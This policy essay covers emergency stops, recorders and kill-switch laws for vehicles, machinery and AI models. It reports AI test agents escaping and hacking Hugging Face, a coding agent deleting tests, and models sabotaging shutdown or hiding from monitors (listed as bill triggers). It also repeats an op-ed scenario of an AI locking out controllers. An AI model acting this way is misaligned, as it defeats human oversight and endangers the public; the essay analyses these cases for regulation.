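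The forum also amended about 90 older vehicle regulations so that they still make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Supporters of separate rules can reasonably question whether anyone would have done this under a general law on autonomous machines. The forum has shown that a sector regulator can act before a problem arises. Regulation 185 covers light four-wheeled vehicles, even though the motorcycle industry's association said in March 2026 that its members made no automated ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

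The new rules, however, are less exact than the older ones. They depend mainly on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley notes that the rules set no numerical performance requirements. So a rule for one kind of machine can still leave much of the detail to the manufacturer.

Countries will also apply the rules differently. The United Nations (2026) gave formal notice of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, and governments have six months from then to object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. China has its own standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027. According to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), the industry ministry considers that this standard covers the core of the UN rules and adds national requirements. The EU has had approval rules for fully automated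 vehicles since 2022 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*).

The United States had no federal regulation for automated driving systems when Sidley reviewed the rules in March 2026, and Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not adopt the UN text as its own. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sought public comment on the draft. NHTSA also requires companies to report incidents involving automated vehicles, and in 2026 it sought to renew that requirement for three years. A 2012 California law fills part of the gap by requiring automated vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision with another vehicle, an object or a person. The requirement applies when a car hits a pedestrian, even if the car barely slows down.

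Some rules require staff as well as equipment. Shanghai's 2026 measures for test vehicles normally require one remote safety officer per vehicle, though officials may allow one officer to supervise up to three. If a driverless vehicle gets stuck, its operator must have staff on the way within 15 minutes, a duty that neither a recorder nor a stop button could replace.

### Factory and warehouse machines

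The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers a far wider range of machines, from presses to self-driving forklifts. It contains two recording duties. Under the first, a machine's control system must log interventions and safety software versions uploaded after sale, and keep the log for five years after each upload. If a maintenance firm installs new software that shortens a robot's braking distance and the robot later hits someone, the log should show which version was running.

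The second duty applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. They must record data on how their software-based safety systems make decisions and keep the data for one year. It is unclear whether the duty covers a robot that learned everything at the factory and no longer changes. Its manufacturer could argue that its behaviour has stopped evolving, even though the robot may be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning.

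Under both duties, manufacturers must make the records available only to show that the machine complies with the regulation, and only when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation gives injured workers and insurers no right to see them. These limits make the records very different from the black box that Winfield and Jirotka have in mind, even though the two may hold much of the same information.

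The regulation has stricter rules for stops. Most machines must have an emergency stop that meets much the same conditions that ISO sets. The stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where several machines work together, it must also halt related equipment that would be dangerous if left running, such as a conveyor feeding a stopped press.

Two kinds of machine are exempt from the emergency stop requirement. The first is portable machines that a person holds or guides by hand. The second is machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger calls for. One example could be a large centrifuge that takes minutes to run down however anyone stops it. An emergency stop button on that machine would give workers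 a false sense of protection, so the designer has to rely on a guard that stays locked until the drum is still. A general duty to fit emergency stops would need a similar exemption, and somebody would have to decide, machine by machine, when it applied.

The regulation's general provisions on stopping, including the one on emergency stops, do not apply to the "travelling function" of mobile machinery, meaning its movement from place to place. A self-driving forklift therefore needs an emergency stop for its lifting gear, while its wheels are subject to separate requirements on braking and immobilisation. It must also either work inside a protected zone or carry sensors that detect people, animals and obstacles, and some forklifts will need both.

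Nobody rides on such a forklift, so the regulation creates the role of remote supervisor. The supervisor receives information and alerts and may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The system must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not operate.

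Taken literally, the condition that the supervisor can see the machine would also block a remote stop when the camera fails. The regulation reduces that danger by requiring the machine to perform its safety functions itself, even when a supervisor is giving the orders. It treats the remote stop as a convenience and relies on guards and sensors to protect people nearby. This is sensible for a machine that moves among workers while its supervisor may be looking elsewhere.

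### Drones, ships and trains

A forklift that loses contact with its supervisor can stop where it is, but a drone in the air can't. EU Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of drone to have a predictable way of regaining a lost radio link or, if that fails, of ending the flight with less danger to people below. A drone of class C5, which operators may fly near buildings above an area cleared of bystanders, also needs a separate way to end the flight. This system has to work independently of the automatic flight controls, force the drone to descend, prevent it from flying sideways under power and soften the impact, for example with a parachute. The rules also require the drone to broadcast its identity and position, but they don't require a protected recorder.

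Ships need recorders that keep data for much longer, because the events leading to a grounding may unfold over a whole watch. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, requires a recorder on passenger ships and on cargo ships of at least 3,000 gross tonnage. The recorder stores conversations on the bridge, radar images, position and engine orders. Under the current standard, the protected capsules keep 48 hours of data and a unit inside the ship keeps 30 days. The bridge must also have an emergency stop for the main engine, separate from the normal controls, but a large ship will travel a long way after the engine stops.

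US rules require a recorder on the leading locomotive of trains that run faster than 30 mph, with 48 hours of data on speed, throttle and brakes. European rules on passenger alarms show how specific a stopping rule can be. If a passenger pulls the alarm while the train is at a platform or just leaving it, the brakes come on directly. Further along the line, the driver has about ten seconds to override the alarm, so the train doesn't have to stop in a tunnel or on a bridge.

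| Machine | Data recorded | Duration | Who may read it | Form of stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, US | Speed, throttle and brake before a crash | 5 seconds, rising to 20 by 2031 | The owner, and others where the law allows | Driver's brake |
| Car, EU | Similar data, with nothing that identifies the car's owner | 5 seconds before a crash | National authorities, for accident research | Driver's brake |
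| Car with automated lane keeping, Regulation 157 | Who was driving, and each request to take over | 2,500 entries, about six months | Depends on national law | Driver steers, brakes or uses a protected switch |
| Automated vehicle, China | Collisions, hard braking and system use (Type I), or continuous data (Type II) | Type I stores each event; Type II runs while the system is active | Courts by order; police under a draft law | Driver takes over, or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition |
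| Self-evolving machinery, EU | Decisions of the safety software | One year | National authority checking compliance | Emergency stop, unless it would not lessen the risk |
| Self-driving forklift, EU | Same, if its behaviour evolves | One year | National authority checking compliance | Remote stop, or move to a safe position |
| Class C5 drone, EU | Identity and position, by broadcast | No protected recording | Anyone in range with a suitable receiver | Separate control that forces it down |
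| Ship | Bridge sound, radar, position and engine orders | 48 hours protected, 30 days on board | Owner and accident investigators | Engine stop on the bridge |
| Locomotive, US | Speed, throttle and brakes | 48 hours | Railway and federal investigators | Emergency brake |

The durations in the table run from 5 seconds to a year, and the longest recordings are not always the most informative. Access also varies. A US car owner can obtain the crash data, while the EU limits similar data to authorities studying accidents. The IEEE group also warned NHTSA that outsiders could plug into a US car's diagnostic port after a crash and copy or delete the recording. An IEEE standard includes a lock for that port, according to IEEE Spectrum, but NHTSA adopted its new timetable as proposed, without adding the lock.

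These differences weaken the case for a common technical specification much more than the case for a common right of access to the recordings. The physical differences between cars and forklifts do not justify letting an injured driver read the recording while denying an injured warehouse worker the same access.

### Machines that fit no sector

The obvious objection to separate rules is that they don't cover some machines. A robot that folds laundry is not a vehicle, and it may never enter a factory. Perlo and colleagues argue that existing robot regulations are ill-suited to machines that are highly autonomous and continue to learn. They mention AI-driven robots that can already unpack groceries with little prior information about the kitchen. If the same model also works in a warehouse, its legal category may depend on where people use it.

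The Chinese rules show how arbitrary the boundaries can be. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, adopted rules in July 2026 for driverless vehicles that deliver goods, sell things or patrol the streets, but excluded street-cleaning vehicles. The city of Yantai's March 2026 rules cover street cleaning and require operators to preserve crash data, so a driverless street sweeper could be subject to a recording duty in Yantai but fall outside the equivalent rules in Longgang. A draft national law published in August 2026 would order government departments to write rules for all these vehicles.

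Supporters of separate rules could reply that a sector can be broad. The Machinery Regulation is a sector rule, but it covers machines by what they do and how they behave, and the EU has generally treated personal care robots as machinery. A robot like Rose's may therefore have a recording duty in Europe before anyone writes a rule for care robots. But a broad category has general requirements, which is the problem separate rules were supposed to solve. The Machinery Regulation does not specify how often a care robot should record its position, or whether it should record a failed call for help.

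Standards can fall behind even in well-established sectors. *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* finds that existing standards, including the US rule and Regulation 160, lack the detailed design requirements needed for the various levels of driving automation. The Robot Report warns of a different problem, "chaos" for manufacturers that have to satisfy different local restrictions. That is an argument for the same robot rule in every country. The UN vehicle forum has gone some way towards common rules across countries without writing one rule for every machine.

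The gap matters most at present for humanoid robots, because their manufacturers intend them for many kinds of work. Two existing ISO standards come close to covering them, but neither is specific to machines that must balance on two legs. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that help people to walk. It requires a documented risk assessment, which Temel argues is hard to provide for a robot whose decisions come from an opaque neural network.

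An emergency stop may need to work differently on a machine that has to balance. A robot arm is bolted to the floor and its brakes engage when the power is cut, but a standing humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. The humanoid may need power for another second or two to crouch or sit, which is closer to a category 1 stop. Its designer must also decide what it does with anything it is carrying.

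ISO began work in 2025 on a standard for this kind of machine, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that actively control their stability. In the same year, an IEEE study group on humanoids identified three subjects that needed new standards: how to classify the robots, how to measure their stability and how they should behave around people. Classification matters particularly to supporters of separate rules, who can't assign a machine to a sector until the sector is defined. Because ISO 25785-1 is limited to industrial robots, a humanoid sold to help an elderly person at home would still depend on the standard for personal care robots, which ISO published before such machines were on sale.

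## The case that the power to stop matters more than the button

General rules and separate rules both mostly tell manufacturers what to fit. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that this leaves out the harder half of the problem, which is ensuring that somebody is entitled to use the stop and will use it. He begins with an escalator at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell in February 2026 and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Riders had a working button both times, though two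 accidents aren't enough to show that the campaign made the difference.

### Four questions about any stop

For Perez, stopping is a legal practice, and the device is only one part of it. He asks four questions about any arrangement for halting a machine:

- What can people halt, how quickly, and with what side effects? He calls this the technical affordance.
- Who may halt it, and against whose objection? This is interruption authority.
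- What evidence justifies a stop? This is the epistemic trigger.
- Whose knowledge counts in deciding that the evidence is there? This is epistemic standing.

He compares the answers for four kinds of system.

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can people halt? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, but only in a set order | One train, which affects the trains around it | Parts of the system, while other parts may keep running |
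| Who may halt it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Several firms, each for the part it controls |
| On what evidence? | A danger anyone can see | Thresholds fixed in advance | Rule books written for each job | Mostly the judgment of the firm that the law regulates |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | That of certified experts and officials | That of passengers and staff | Developer, deployer and user each know a part, and no law combines it |

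Lawmakers can improve an emergency stop without changing the equipment, as California did for oil refineries. US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers who noticed a danger first had only the right to refuse work they reasonably believed could kill or seriously injure them. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

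Operators can misread a warning even when they have both the equipment and the authority to stop. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off in the middle of the night at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas. The operators blamed a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

Perez uses an invented kitchen fire to illustrate the question of whose knowledge counts. A software agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The child can see the smoke, but the system accepts instructions only from account holders. Railways once solved this problem by giving many workers the authority to stop a train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, drivers, guards and gatekeepers carried detonators, small charges clipped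 to the rail and set off by a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

### A stop that no statute provided for

The US government stopped two AI models in June 2026 without any law written for the purpose. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, a version with some of these safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company could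 not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

All four questions came up. Anthropic had only a crude way to stop the model, so a restriction aimed at foreigners became a worldwide shutdown. The department's authority came from export rules, and Perez notes that it never published the directive. As evidence, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the filters, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Each side thought its own assessment of the model's safety should prevail, and there was no procedure for deciding between them.

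Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. The government let access resume in stages, and Fable was back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez compares this with the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration also acted on preliminary evidence, in March 2019, but under an aviation statute that gives it emergency powers, so nobody had to invent a procedure during the emergency. In November 2020 it lifted the ban and published a list of corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

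Legal commentators drew much the same conclusion about the events of June. Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset but no coherent rules on when to use that power, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes how customers in Britain lost both models without warning because of a foreign government's order. Britain has similar export powers under a 2002 Act, but Parliament designed them mainly to keep risky technology from leaving the country.

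Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### What ended the harm in 1,213 incidents

One case can't show whether the usual problem is a lack of authority to stop the system, so Perez turned to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether anything could have. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed in advance. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents,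 which left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80 per cent. In the other 241, companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical stop built into the system worked in 32 cases, or 13 per cent of the stops. Perez concludes that the halted systems usually differed from the rest because an institution had the power and the opportunity to act.

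This is weak evidence about emergency stops on machines. The database collects things that went wrong, so a worker who hits the button and saves a colleague's hand will probably never appear in it. Perez accepts that such successes are less likely to be recorded. His definition of a stop is also much broader than a button, since it includes a company taking its product off the market. Some of the coding is hard to follow. Perez counts a stop when Uber suspended its driverless tests after a car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but not when a shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one bruising a child, on the grounds that the harm was already complete.

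The 972 incidents without a stop are more direct evidence on whether devices or authority matter more. In 340 of them a stop was available but nobody used it, and in the other 632 a stop was possible but did not exist. Perez attributes 506 of those 632 to a lack of legal authority to carry out or compel a stop that was already technically possible, and the other 126 to a lack of technology. One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, and it could have been switched off, but no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it.

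The balance reverses for physical harm and for autonomous systems. The table divides the 632 cases in two ways, one in the first four rows and the other in the last three.

| Cases | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
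| Systems with little or no autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row supports those who want to require devices. Of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents. Perez, the leading advocate of putting authority before devices, also wants to require them. He would mandate a clearly marked manual control on any physical equipment that a software agent operates, so that anyone present, including the child in the burning kitchen, could start a safe stop without a password or training.

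But the missing technology was often not a button. Perez's main examples are the mall robot and a Tesla that drove under a white lorry in 2016 while Autopilot was steering, killing the driver. The driver had a brake pedal, but according to Perez, no software existed that could recognise the danger in time. These cases therefore support automatic hazard detection at least as much as a manual control. The physical cases also include 18 chatbots, mostly linked to self-harm or bad medical advice, for which an emergency stop on a machine is irrelevant.

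Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models coding the cases agreed in 91 per cent of them on whether AI was central, in 80 per cent on what stopped the system, and in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, deliberately choosing difficult ones, and changed the answer in five, which suggests that the models sometimes made the same mistake.

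The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less secure, because Perez has no agreement rate for it and it depends on a rule he wrote for the coders. The rule told them to record the missing element as legal whenever the harm came from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes. Perez thought that such cases mainly lacked a duty to remove the content, but he acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen it in advance either. When he reversed the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, the share missing legal authority fell from 80 to 68 per cent. The rule appears among both models' reasons in 249 of the 506 legal cases, and counting all of these as technical would lower the share to 41 per cent and reverse the headline finding.

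This rule affects the reversal for physical harm less, because most deepfake cases fall into the other categories. But Perez did not plan the comparison in advance, only 35 of the cases involve autonomous systems, and the models agreed less on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. The same caution applies to his finding that autonomous systems were stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for systems with little or no autonomy. He can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

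### Forty laws and standards

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything: the EU AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws, one Vietnamese law and one Californian law. Most of these act on a service or its users. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

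Only three of the seven can reach a system while it is running. The EU AI Act requires a stop control on high-risk systems but gives no public authority the power to use it. Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that firms build the means of shutting down, so an official might order a shutdown that the system has no means of carrying out. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to combining duties on firms with a public power to stop systems. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require a suspension or recall themselves.

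Even where a duty to stop exists, the regulated firm often decides whether it applies. The EU Act's duty to suspend a risky system, for example, depends on the judgment of the deployer, who works from the provider's instructions and usually can't inspect the model. California and New York define more precisely which incidents a developer must report, including a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell the authorities, but neither state's law gives the officials who receive the report any power to stop the model.

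Seven out of forty looks very low partly because of what the forty include. Thirteen are state laws on companion chatbots, which mostly deal with disclosure and with users in crisis. Counting those laws as one entry would make the figure seven out of 28. Many of the rest are company policies and voluntary standards, which could not be binding law anyway.

Perez's survey excludes laws, such as vehicle codes, on activities that existed before AI. Texas law, for instance, directs a state department to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe condition. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The survey also leaves out UNECE's lane keeping regulation and the EU's Machinery Regulation. Perez's claim that the law on stopping is thin therefore applies to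 laws written specifically for AI. Regulators have many more powers over cars and factory machines, which fits his finding that physical cases rarely lack legal authority.

### American proposals to give the government a switch

The first major American attempt to require a means of shutting down AI models was a California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the training run, the model and every modified version under their control. They would also have had to write down in advance when they would do so and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Some operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too. The bill did not give an official the power to order a running model to stop.

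Perez identifies a federal bill of July 2026 as the first American proposal to do that. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) links the bill to an incident that had become public days earlier. About 1,200 OpenAI software agents that were being tested for hacking ability had found a way onto the internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences before anyone knew where it came from.

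| Proposal | What triggers action | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Conditions the developer sets in advance | The developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, federal | A listed incident that has already occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security orders the firm to act | Introduced in July 2026 and sent to a House subcommittee |
| PAUSE Act, California | A user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours | The chatbot goes silent until the firm's own moderator has reviewed the exchange | Not enacted |
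| Stop Rogue AI Act, federal | None | A federal standards institute publishes guidelines | Introduced in 2026 |

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing, at cloud prices, to develop. It would cover firms that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Covered firms would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and could change the definitions every year.

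The Secretary could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four such incidents:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
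- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The firm would then have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check this by audit or inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The preserved data would give investigators something like an event recorder after a stop. Perez found a duty to preserve data in none of the other proposals he examined.

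An order would affect a household robot or a warehouse machine only indirectly. If the machine relied on a large model running in a data centre, an order to stop the model would also stop the machine's decision-making. The firm would have to tell the machine's operator about the order, but the bill does not address what the machine should do next.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, sponsored by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, is much more modest. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely, but firms would be free to ignore them, as Common Dreams points out. The bill was introduced the same day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. In Britain, an MP has proposed amending forthcoming legislation to let the government shut down an AI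 system that had escaped control.

### Who decides, and on what grounds?

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches before anyone has settled who may use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Perez asks nearly the same questions, but he treats them as a list of what a law should contain, while Klaassen and Frazier see the proposed laws' vagueness about them as a danger.

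The AI Kill Switch Act supports their point about triggers. A loss-of-control scenario needs no death or damage. Suppose a firm asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The agent has arguably pursued a goal that its operator did not intend, so the Secretary could issue an order. The order would have to be "proportionate" to the incident, and shutting the whole system down over a few deleted tests would clearly not be, but the Secretary would also be the first to judge whether the order was proportionate.

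The triggers are too narrow in other respects. The June suspension was based on a method for getting round a model's filters, which is not one of the four listed incidents. The bill would not have authorised that suspension, and it would not have prevented it, because it does not limit the government's use of export controls. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. It excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion still applies once the agents have escaped the test. An unreleased model would also have earned no revenue, so it would fall below the bill's threshold unless Homeland Security rewrote the definition. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* presents the bill as Congress's reply to the break-in, but the sponsor's draft is dated 13 July,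 eight days before OpenAI disclosed what had happened.

Perez also objects that the Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, even if disaster was plainly imminent. He would allow emergency orders to avert serious, imminent harm, directed at cloud companies and other infrastructure firms as well as the developer. That would make the power more useful in a real emergency but also easier to misuse.

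People worry about misuse partly because of who holds office. The Next Web notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues more broadly that governments will inevitably take more control of advanced AI because the security risks are real, but that trusting them blindly would leave the technology with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrate it.

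Supporters can reasonably reply that the June suspension already showed the government can cut off worldwide access to an AI model on short notice, and that a statute would at least attach conditions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a firm could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The firm could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. However, asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so a firm could be shut down for a week before it got an answer from the same official who issued the order. The bill also doesn't make its procedure the only route, so an administration that disliked the conditions could use export controls again.

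Court review may not restrain a determined government either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium", so the department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt of court. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

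To prevent this kind of open-ended stop, Perez would require each order to give reasons, to expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and to explain how the system could return to service. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for resuming service. Adding these requirements would be a small change to the bill and would answer much of the concern about abuse without weakening the government's ability to act immediately.

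The bill's penalties may be too weak for the largest firms. A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A firm that earned $10 billion a year from a model would take in about $27 million a day, so paying the fine could cost less than obeying, at least until the Attorney General obtained a court order.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office published supporters' statements with the bill. One supporter argues that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Another argues that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will be able to sell them for riskier work and win customers from competitors. If that is true, firms also have a reason to build these controls without a mandate.

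The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, arguing that the switch would itself cause disaster. In its opening scenario, an AI system changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers, then attacks air traffic control while planes are in the air. Perez would partly agree about the danger, since a command that anyone can imitate invites attack. He cites a real case in which a software agent shut itself down and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. He proposes verifying who is giving the command and whether they are entitled to give it, using a mechanism that the agent can't alter.

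Even a properly authorised stop could do serious damage if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules about what firms must be able to do. But when the Secretary orders a shutdown, the bill requires the response to be proportionate to the incident and does not require anyone to weigh the harm the shutdown would cause.

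## The case against a mandate

Some objections to compulsory stops and recorders concern the devices themselves, and would remain even if officials used their powers well. Opponents argue that a compulsory stop can make an unsafe machine look safe, and that a recorder also records the people around the machine. They add that attackers can misuse a stop and that small manufacturers will struggle with the cost. Careful drafting could answer many of these objections, but some apply to any mandate.

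### False assurance

The argument about false assurance comes partly from research on government software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. In a typical case, a judge sees a program's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend.

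| What the policy asks for | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions by computer alone | 20 | An official who approves every result satisfies the wording |
| Human discretion | 14 | People tend to accept bad advice and overrule good advice |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and explanations can increase trust in wrong answers |

Governments often adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict more accurately than their staff. They then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the decision unaided. Green finds that people do this badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whom the program would have released. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to a machine but doesn't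 eliminate it.

Green argues that an ineffective check does harm because it persuades officials to accept software they would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to use it as long as they exercised discretion. Green replies that if the court would not have allowed COMPAS without this check, it had little reason to allow it with a check that doesn't work. The check also shifts blame away from the software. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

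A regulator could make the same mistake with a machine. It might approve a pavement robot that often fails to detect wheelchairs, on the grounds that a remote supervisor can stop it.

Elish (2019), an anthropologist, explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* why the blame falls on whoever is nearest the controls. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to handle whatever the automation can't. The operator loses practice but remains formally responsible. When something fails, the operator's mistake is often the last and most visible one, so the press and officials focus on it.

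In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the recurring blockage that set off the accident, but early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

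In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but not yet on this aircraft. Under its certification standard, the autopilot was working correctly as long as it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

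Green's evidence does not show that an emergency stop is useless, because he studied people judging predictions they could not check at the time. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a press doesn't need to understand the machine to know that it should stop. Green's findings apply better to a remote supervisor deciding from a camera image whether a robot has misread a situation. Whether that supervisor can react in time is a separate question.

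Green doesn't propose abolishing human oversight either. He would require an agency to justify the software itself, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval before using it. A rule for machines could likewise bar manufacturers from counting a stop in their risk assessments until trials show that ordinary users can operate it. False assurance is therefore an argument against a rule that accepts a stop in place of a safer machine, but not against one that requires both.

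Elish's objection is harder to answer by drafting the mandate carefully. She accepts that operators don't always take the blame, citing the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The operator could not have known that it had malfunctioned, and the blame went to the manufacturer. This suggests that people blame operators who seem to have had a chance to prevent the accident. A compulsory stop button makes every operator seem to have had that chance, even one who had half a second to press it.

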